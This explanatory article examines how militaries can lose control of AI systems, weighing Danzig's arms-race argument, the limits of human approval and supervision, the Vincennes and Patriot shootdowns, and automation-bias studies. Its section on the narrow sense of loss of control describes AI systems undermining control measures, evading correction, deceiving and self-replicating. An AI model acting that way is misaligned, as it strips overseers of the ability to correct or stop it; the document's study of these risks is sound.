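# Reducing the risk of loss of control in military AI, and what human control over operations can and cannot do

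## What does it mean for a military to lose control of an AI system?

A military loses control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when the system causes serious effects that the military did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Armed forces use AI to find targets, guide weapons, probe computer networks and keep units supplied. Many of these systems are too complex for their operators to predict in detail, and some act faster than a person can follow. The usual safeguard is a person who approves each action, or who watches and can step in, but the people who design, command and regulate these systems disagree about how much that person can prevent. Engineers can also build limits into a system and test it before use, defence ministries can write rules and plan for failure, and rival states can agree on ways to keep an accident from escalating into war.

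An event must meet both conditions in the definition to count as a loss of control. A strike that kills civilians because a commander accepted their deaths is not a loss of control, because someone intended the strike. A gun that swings toward a friendly vehicle is a near miss if its crew promptly stops it by cutting the power. What counts as "promptly" depends on the system. A few seconds may be too long for a missile battery, while a supply system can send fuel to the wrong port for a day before the harm becomes irreversible.

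In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig expected loss of control to come from accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. An accident is a fault or a mistake. For example, a technician might load last month's map into an armed drone, which then attacks a bridge that friendly troops now hold. An emergent effect is an unforeseen result of systems interacting, even when each works as designed. Two rival navies might have robot patrol boats, one programmed to approach any vessel that speeds up and the other to speed up whenever a vessel approaches. The boats could collide before either headquarters has read the first alert. Sabotage is deliberate interference by an outsider or an insider, such as a contractor who tampers with training images so that recognition software labels ambulances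 as missile launchers. None of these invented cases involves a machine that turns on its owner, and Danzig told the trade news site Breaking Defense (2018) that "error is as important as malevolence."

### A broad sense and a narrow one

AI safety researchers often use "loss of control" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition covers both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining control measures in pursuit of their own goals. Only the second is loss of control in the narrow sense, where a system acts against its operators or evades correction. The document cites evidence that today's systems have used limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios, but treats it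 as evidence about components of loss of control, well short of a full loss.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead defines loss of control as the point at which a system has diverged so far from its authorized constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. A system can meet this definition without having a hostile goal, but it must break its constraints. The definition would therefore exclude the two patrol boats, because each followed its instructions to the end.

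A glossary that US experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts (Brookings, 2024) has an entry for each sense. It defines "loss of control" as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and lists deception, self-replication and misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) among the causes. A separate entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", covers a technological chain reaction that governments cannot quickly halt. It also covers a crisis in which every machine may be working perfectly but governments can no longer tell which of their own moves will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side's moves are deliberate.

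*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to connect the two senses. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose this ability because AI disrupts what they are doing, even if no AI gains control in their place. The paper adds that control depends on who holds it and at what level. On this view, a battery crew can lose control of its launcher while its government keeps control of the war, or the reverse.

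Until recently, military planners could leave loss of control in the narrow sense to AI researchers, because a program that sorts radar echoes has no goals to pursue against its crew. The risk is harder to dismiss with general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Armed forces now use such systems in war. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

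The two senses also call for different remedies. A stop button works well against a faulty system if someone presses it in time, but it is little help against a system that can work around it. Accidents and bad interactions are probably the more common danger, since they can happen even when a system lacks that ability. But a force that prepares only for them is assuming that its software will never resist correction.

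### What militaries use AI for

Under the US Defense Department's definition, which the Brookings glossary reproduces, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition covers weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon can still have a human supervisor.

In September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system. In a working paper on the draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the definition "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!,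 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the definition is less settled than it looks, because it may not be possible to say in advance which combination of components is the weapon. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one component may spot the target, another confirm it and another fire, and these roles may change with the circumstances.

Decision-support systems sort data and suggest targets or plans, but leave the formal decision to a person. The chatbot in the Iran war is one such system. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes descriptive uses (gathering and presenting data from many sensors), predictive uses (finding patterns and estimating what comes next) and prescriptive uses (recommending a course of action). She notes that the output lacks the context people typically need to make sense of human behaviour. When a military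 loses control of such a system, a person still gives every order, and the harm comes from a long run of orders that all rest on the same undetected error.

Cyber tools search networks for weaknesses, to exploit them or to fix them before someone else does. They can spread beyond their target, and Danzig's report for CNAS lists computer viruses among the things one country might accidentally release and another might suffer from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out models with advanced hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous study because they could power cyber agents that need no human direction.

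Logistics and planning systems forecast demand for spare parts, route fuel or draft schedules. They are the least alarming military uses of AI because their errors usually unfold slowly enough for someone to notice, but a bad forecast can still leave a brigade without ammunition.

### One attack, from sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case, a drone patrols a road where a commander expects to find a mobile rocket launcher. Its camera picks up a vehicle, and software labels it a launcher and determines its position. The next step, which the US military calls target validation, is to check that the target still serves the commander's aims, that the location is accurate, and that the attack would comply with the law of war and the force's own rules on when to fire. A person or a machine then decides to fire, and the missile is in the air for perhaps twenty seconds.

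Human approval and human supervision are both forms of human control over operations, but they differ in when a person can intervene. Under human approval (a human "in the loop"), a person must confirm each attack before the system carries it out. Under human supervision (a human "on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If a system has neither, the human is "out of the loop".

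| Step | Human approval | Human supervision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software labels the vehicle | Operator can inspect the image and reject the label | Operator can inspect the image while the system carries on | Nobody looks |
| Validation | Staff can strike the target off the list | Operator can halt the process on seeing a problem | Software applies rules that people wrote earlier |
| Decision to fire | Nothing happens until the operator confirms | The system fires unless the operator vetoes in time | The system fires |
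| Missile in flight | Operator can abort, if the missile and the radio link allow it | Operator can abort, if the missile and the radio link allow it | Nobody can abort |

Approval and supervision differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is distracted or the enemy jams the radio, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, while a supervised drone goes ahead with the attack unless its designers programmed it to stop when the link drops. Supervisors may also have only a limited time to veto an attack, as Bode describes.

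Approval has its own weakness, which arises in the rows higher up the table. By the time the operator sees a request to fire, software has already chosen which vehicle to show and which images to leave out. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a study from the US National Defense University, describes operators at intermediate levels of autonomy as working within "machine-curated options". The operator may be free to refuse to fire on the launcher but not know that an earlier image, which the software left out, showed children beside it.

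### Why states dispute "meaningful human control"

Many states and campaigners want a legal standard, which they call meaningful human control, that would rule out such empty approval. It would require people to understand a weapon, be able to direct its use, and be more than nominally present. The Brookings glossary divides meaningful human control into three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible.

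In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at the British government's defence laboratory, credit the campaign group Article 36 with popularising the phrase "meaningful human control". They also describe its opposite, nominal human control, in which an organisation puts a person into the system mainly to satisfy a policy, and the person lacks the time, understanding or power to change what happens. That person may still be blamed afterwards.

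A NATO research team made the idea more exact by defining six dimensions of control. The person should have a free choice among the possible courses of action, the means to change the system's behaviour and the time to do it, and should understand the situation, understand the system and be able to predict what the system will do. The team treated every dimension as a matter of degree, which creates a legal difficulty because the term sets no threshold for sufficient control. A supervisor with eight seconds to intervene has more control than one with two, but the term doesn't establish whether eight is enough. Boardman and McNeish report that a number of states have objected in the UN talks that the term is too ambiguous to build policy or law on.

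As a result, governments use competing wordings. Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement", while the US directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Reaching Critical Will (2025), which follows disarmament talks, recorded a debate in Geneva over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. The choice of noun matters because a commander can arguably exercise judgment once, when sending the weapon out, whereas control suggests that someone can still change what it does.

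The dispute is about rules as well as vocabulary. According to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report that Yu summarises, US and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the UN talks in September 2026 cutting the text. They reportedly removed requirements that people review AI-selected targets before an attack and that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, at a review conference in November, Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Red Cross again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

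The complaint about vagueness is fair but not decisive, because the law of war already relies on imprecise terms, such as the duty to take "feasible" precautions, and officers learn to apply them. The six dimensions also give an inspector concrete things to check in a particular system. States have not yet agreed on how much of each is enough, and some would prefer not to have a binding standard.

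### Control before the operation begins

Sometimes nobody can supervise a system while it runs. Boardman and McNeish give several reasons: an enemy may cut communications, a defence against incoming missiles may have to react faster than a person can, and there may be too many machines or the data may be too complex for the people watching. People can then control the system only through decisions they made earlier. Engineers choose the training data and decide which actions the software can take. Testers decide whether it is fit for use. Commanders decide whether to deploy it, and they can restrict where, for how long and against what it operates.

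Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy and argue that, as autonomy increases, human judgment moves to an earlier stage and deliberation at the point of action disappears. At the lowest level, a person makes the decision using data that AI has organised. At the third, the system carries out constrained tasks while a person oversees it. At the fourth, people exercise authority through the system's design and authorisation, and at the fifth there is not even strategic oversight at the moment of action.

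Breaking Defense reported that Danzig thinks militaries should accept this and design safeguards in from the start, because it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches the operator. Before the drone on the road takes off, for example, a commander can confine it to ten kilometres of road and forty minutes of flight, and an engineer can set its weapon to be disabled near the village. People can make these choices without time pressure, and the limits still apply if the radio fails or the operator looks away. But neither the commander nor the engineer can know then that a school bus will break down next to the launcher, which someone watching the live picture might see if they had enough time to look.

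## Why might military superiority increase the risk?

Armed forces usually want better technology than their rivals because they expect it to make their country safer. In his 2018 CNAS report *Technology Roulette*, Danzig accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek superiority but argues that superiority is not the same as security. He expects progress towards superiority to increase the risk that the military will lose control of what it creates.

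Danzig starts from the premise that new military systems are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. A complex system can fail in more ways than anyone can list, and when an opaque one fails, the people running it cannot see why. Because the systems are novel, operators have no long record to learn from. This is a bigger problem in war than in civilian life because, as Danzig told Breaking Defense, companies can test self-driving cars on public roads, but an armed force cannot rehearse what an enemy will do. Interactive systems can pass their errors to one another. Danzig concludes from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks that the United States will lose control "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways."

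Deterring attacks is the usual justification for military superiority, but deterrence cannot prevent accidents. It works by persuading an enemy that attacking would do it more harm than good, and nobody decides to have an accident. A software fault could make a rival's patrol boat ram a frigate however powerful the frigate's navy is. This argument is weaker for sabotage, because a saboteur chooses to act and may fear punishment, at least if investigators can trace the act.

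Technology also spreads. Danzig cites the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as evidence that the United States cannot count on keeping a monopoly, and he expects the states that catch up to have less ambitious and less well-funded safety standards. Secrecy used to slow this spread. The Stimson Center's *The Red Cell Project* describes a period when governments could restrict access to the expensive programmes that produced stealth jets and precision-guided weapons. They are less able to do this with AI, because private companies develop it and sell it to the public.

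Danzig's report includes a checklist that Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, used before launching a programme. Matheny wanted an estimate of how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon. He also wanted to know whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole or copied it.

The spread of a technology does not prove that American superiority caused the spread. If rivals or commercial laboratories would have built the same system a year later, American restraint would have delayed the risk by only a year. Danzig's argument is stronger for inventions that need a government's budget and that other states would not attempt until they saw them work.

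### More systems, many more interactions

As more states field a technology, more systems come into contact. The number of possible pairs among *n* systems is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so going from five systems to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. Some failures occur only when three systems interact, and 20 systems have 1,140 possible groups of three.

The same arithmetic shows why a rival's response matters. Suppose the United States and a rival each begin with five systems. The United States then doubles its number, and the rival catches up.

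| Systems fielded | Pairs within the US force | Pairs within the rival's force | Pairs with one system from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 US, 5 rival | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 US, 5 rival | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 US, 10 rival | 45 | 45 | 100 |

The United States can, at least in principle, test its own systems against each other before a crisis. Neither side can test the pairs in the last column beforehand, and the number of these pairs grows from 25 to 100.

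These counts don't predict accidents, because most pairs of systems will never interact (a fuel-planning program has little to do with an enemy's sonar) and most interactions will be harmless. But it is hard to know beforehand which ones will matter, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped cause US share prices to plunge within minutes.

Danzig therefore thinks that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. This makes it harder for him to show that the risk is rising, since each interaction might be getting safer faster than the number of interactions grows. Something similar has happened in civil aviation, where airlines carry many times more passengers than in the early 1970s, yet fewer people die in crashes. But airlines and regulators share what they learn from a crash, and they rarely face an opponent trying to cause one. Armed forces keep many of their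 failures secret and always have to plan for such opponents.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

Danzig uses the start of the First World War as an example of a complex system running out of control. In Breaking Defense's account, the great powers relied on railways, telegraphs, mass mobilisation and quick-firing guns, which nobody had used together on such a scale. Leaders were under pressure to strike first because they had a chance to deploy a huge army before the other side was ready. When Kaiser Wilhelm II asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

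The example supports Danzig's point about the spread of technology. Prussia used railways and rapid mobilisation to win its wars of 1866 and 1870. Within 25 years, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, every other European great power except Britain had adopted the main features of the Prussian system, which cancelled Germany's advantage.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is less convincing as an example of leaders trapped by their own war plans. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, told the Kaiser that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. But HistoryNet reports that his staff had also drawn up a careful plan for an attack in the east, which Moltke did not mention. The railway planners also practised rerouting in their yearly exercises. In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the historian Francis Gavin notes that scholars have challenged the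 older view that the war was inadvertent or that rigid mobilisation schedules caused it. Van Evera (1984) instead emphasises the mistaken belief, widespread in prewar Europe, that the attacker had the advantage. To the extent that leaders chose war, 1914 is an example of bad judgment rather than lost control.

The analogy still has some value. Because the Kaiser could not check what Moltke told him, the plan's complexity left him dependent on Moltke. The pressure to strike first could also return. Breaking Defense gives the example of a cyber weapon built to exploit particular flaws in an enemy's software. Once the enemy starts fixing those flaws, the weapon's owner has to use it before it stops working.

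### What Danzig proposes

Danzig sees no way to eliminate these risks or even to keep them from growing, and he expects human operators to be of little and declining help. His remedies are meant to make accidents somewhat rarer and less harmful:

- Plan for failure. The military should assume that accidents, emergent effects and sabotage will happen to it, and move some of its planning effort from deliberate attacks to unintended events.
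- Design for failure. Engineers should build in features that limit the damage and make recovery easier, and they should do so before the military comes to depend on the technology.
- Work with opponents. Rival states should agree on ways to report accidents, share controls and prepare joint contingency plans, as well as on norms and treaties. Danzig considers this the most demanding of his proposals.

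None of them requires the United States to give up its lead.

### Can a disciplined organisation prevent accidents?

Danzig's argument resembles one that the sociologist Charles Perrow made in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow classified technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. When interactions are complex, a fault in one part can affect another in ways the operators did not foresee. When the parts are tightly coupled, a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow held that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems with both properties if they run for long enough, as Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy explain in *Viewpoint*, an essay that applies his framework to AI. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

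A well-known example is the explosion of a Titan II nuclear missile in Arkansas in 1980. A worker dropped a tool that pierced the missile's fuel tank, and the missile later exploded, throwing its warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. In ASIS's *Editor's Note* (2017), Eric Schlosser, who wrote a book about the accident, criticises the instinct to blame "the little guy". He argues that a dropped tool could not have had such an effect if the system had worked properly.

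Other researchers think that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology safely. Their examples of "high-reliability organisations" include the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), these crews have excellent safety records even though their systems are complex and interdependent. High-reliability organisations defer to expertise, work hard to learn from their failures, and can shift authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

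Both camps can find support in the history of nuclear weapons. There have been accidents and close calls, but no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, as Rowan (2015) points out in *A Perfect Record*. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes this partly to designers who used conservative techniques and kept unnecessarily complex software out of critical functions. Her explanation partly reconciles the two theories, because it credits engineers with avoiding the complexity that worried Perrow.

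An armed force probably could not get the same benefit while putting complex AI into more and more of its systems. A carrier crew becomes reliable partly by working with much the same equipment for years. If its AI models changed every few months, the crew would have little time to learn how each one fails. Even a very disciplined navy cannot make its rivals adopt its habits, and their systems are involved in many of the interactions that could go wrong.

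*Machine Failing* criticises both theories' treatment of military software as too narrow. A crew may do everything right and still have an accident because of a flaw that arose years earlier, when officials bought the system or programmers wrote its code.

### Does a technological lead pay for safety?

A rich and advanced military can afford test ranges and independent inspectors that a poorer one cannot, and a comfortable lead gives it time to use them. These advantages may not offset the added danger. A second CNAS paper, on autonomous weapons, treats risk as both the probability and the consequences of losing control. Safety spending may lower the probability while more powerful weapons make the consequences worse.

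Superiority can also reduce other dangers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts how the United States developed precision weapons, stealth and better sensors in the 1970s and 1980s, partly so that NATO could hold back Soviet tanks without relying on the threat of nuclear escalation. In 1991, a coalition with these weapons won its ground war against Iraq in 100 hours and suffered very few casualties. Even if Danzig is right that such technology causes more accidents, a country might still be safer with it.

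But a lead improves safety only if leaders choose to use it for that purpose, and recent American decisions suggest that they are not doing so. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that the number of programmes the office oversees then fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. Still, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it did not identify a case of this happening.

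The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is also understaffed. GAO found that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Hegseth publicly defended the choice in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that he would accept more uncertainty about new weapons so that troops could have them sooner. In a January 2026 strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called, he described military AI as a race and told senior leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment." He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of public release. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials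 should remove "blockers," and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warned of this reasoning. It argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that states could cut corners on testing because they believed they were in one. A state that thinks it is about to lose its lead will probably use that lead to move faster. The leader can lower its own safety standards, although Danzig assumed that the states behind the United States would have the weaker ones.

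### The risks of moving slowly

Danzig himself now wants the US military to adopt AI faster. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, a paper for the RAND research institute, Danzig (2025) warns that officials urgently need to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. In July 2025, he told the podcast ChinaTalk that the Pentagon was already aware of AI and needed "to get out of bed" rather than a wake-up call.

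Danzig's main reason is that AI can find weaknesses in software for attackers and defenders alike. A state that gets a new capability first can repair its own systems before others attack them, but it has to hurry because competitors catch up quickly. He thinks people tend to exaggerate the gaps between countries, although even a short-lived gap can be critical if the leading side knows how to use it.

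He also warns against waiting for a perfect solution. As Under Secretary of the Navy in the 1990s, he pressed to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, while some officers preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg helped him by dismissing that hope as a fantasy.

This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since Danzig never asked the United States to stop seeking superiority. He still worries about accidents, and told ChinaTalk that if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the United States, officials might not know whether an opponent had ordered the attack, let the software escape or lost control of it. He also said that competition can lead frightened states to do "all kinds of bad acts", but that their fears may be justified.

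His two positions are most compatible when militaries use speed for defence. A navy that is slow to repair its networks leaves them open to sabotage, one of the three sources of lost control he identified in 2018, so delay can increase the risk he wants to reduce. But he also sees a huge advantage in being the first to hide tools for a future attack in an opponent's software, as a deterrent. Those tools would create more interactions that nobody can test, and an opponent that found one during a crisis might mistake it for the start of an attack.

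## When can a human operator catch a machine's mistake?

To catch a machine's mistake, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible. Danzig told Breaking Defense that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think." In *Patriot Wars*, an account of more than 35 years as a psychologist working on US Army air defence, Hawley (2017) calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. The records of three mistaken shootdowns by US forces support much of what he describes.

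### How operators miss errors

An air defence crew usually sees a symbol that a computer has drawn from radar data rather than the aircraft it fires at. The crew also relies on what Hawley calls "a machine intermediary" to know whether the computer is working properly. Breaking Defense's reporter pointed out that a person who gets all the data from the machine is not really an independent check on it. Suppose software labels construction workers carrying pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers. Even a conscientious operator will approve the attack if they see only the label, but one who can see the video might notice the pipes.

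To catch a machine's mistake, an operator needs a source of information that would not be wrong at the same time for the same reason, such as another ship's radar or a telephone call to an airport. A second screen fed by the same radar doesn't help. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, raises a different objection, that nobody really understands AI's inner workings. This makes failures harder to predict. But an operator who can see that an object is a pipe can reject the label "rocket launcher" without knowing how the program arrived at it.

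Operators need time to read even good evidence. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly. A crew facing a slower threat may still have only a minute to compare a radar track with an airline timetable while other alarms sound.

Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. This bias grows during long periods when the machine is right. It can lead an operator to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The second error is harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check.

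People are also bad at staying alert for hours when nothing happens, and automation leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but often more indicators to watch. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the US Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Automation also weakens operators' skills. Hawley reports that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls lose some of their basic flying ability. Simulators can help, but the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are difficult to simulate.

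A sudden takeover is the worst time for an operator to discover that they don't understand what the machine is doing. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot and left the crew to fly manually. According to Breaking Defense, the junior pilot apparently panicked and pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. The pilot had to work out what the aircraft was doing while flying it, and a weapons operator who takes over halfway through an engagement has the same problem.

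### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the decision to fire came just over seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft.

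The mistake began with a transponder signal. Aircraft transponders answer an electronic query with a code, and a crewman received a military code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his query at the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and the area it covered did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so the code may well have come from another aircraft on the ground there. He could see only the code his equipment reported, and he announced an F-14. The ship's main tracking system never registered a military code for the airliner.

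The crew then checked an independent source, the flight schedule, but misread it. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical command, a sailor found no matching airliner in the schedule. The control room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. With more time, he might have allowed for the delay.

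One officer did suspect the truth, and he jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the warning. Rogers was directing a gun battle at the time, and when one of his two guns jammed, he turned the ship so sharply that loose objects flew across the control room.

The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner but trusted another ship's radar too much to say so. He had aimed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but it did not respond. It also gave off none of the emissions he expected from an F-14, and it was climbing steadily. Cox writes that the commander kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture.

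When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a crewman on the Vincennes began reporting that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. It was climbing, and his display showed its altitude rising. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own display. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The investigation's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who expects an attack rejects information that does not fit that expectation.

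Cox has another explanation. The ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The investigation's timeline gives this some support. In the two minutes or so before the launch, a crewman briefly called up the old number, then assigned to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two others later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, but its actual speed was about 380. The explanations are compatible, since a mix-up over numbers could have started the false report and stress could have stopped anyone from checking it.

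The inexperience of the officer coordinating air defence made things worse. He had learned the post on the job, and he pressed the wrong buttons several times while his console prompted him to select a weapon. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that putting him in that post had removed a double check on the reports. By then Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

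Crist believed that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one error decided the outcome, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft closing on his ship as a possible attacker. If Crowe was right, a more careful crew might still have fired. Earlier decisions mattered more. Cox notes that Rogers had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, which put him in a gun battle beneath an airline route.

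The Vincennes is an odd example of failing to catch a machine's mistake, because the radar data were accurate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system even identified the aircraft correctly as an airliner, and that the crew rejected its output. But Crowe's account says the navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and left that judgment to people. The case shows that operators can introduce errors when the machine's data are correct.

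### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot missile system did make mistakes. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which a human must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto shots. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly and civilian aircraft, and when the army first fielded it in the 1980s, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode.

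That changed in 1991, when crews needed the automatic mode against Iraq's fast Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the army became complacent after the war. It cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people, although he had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. Its crews went into the 2003 invasion of Iraq believing the system was nearly always right.

In the first shootdown, two airmen died after the computer classified their British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators depended on that classification and had little time to question it. They had been trained to trust the system, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

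Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but either did not know or forgot in the rush that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire by itself. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the radar had reported one, locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain it had hit a plane.

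Commanders had held the launchers back as a safeguard, but this contributed to the problem by turning a routine order to get ready into an order to fire. After the second shootdown, the air force barred crews from engaging anything without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

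### What experiments show

Accidents show how a human check can fail, but not how often it does. Until recently, most experiments on automation bias used small American samples, and few tested military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

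In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong. Those with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

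Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their 25% figure includes every change of answer, even those that corrected a mistake, so it is not an error rate.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in rounds where a careful person could see the right one. Using a model, they estimated the rate at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

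This result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It does not show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The rate also leaves out cases where a cadet's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice confirmed it. Those errors would also go uncaught in a real operation.

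The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but the same habit will lead well-trained officers to trust a bad system if the description is false.

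Kahn and colleagues also report that people failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure is a poor measure of distrust because it appears to include trials in which people already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to change their answer.

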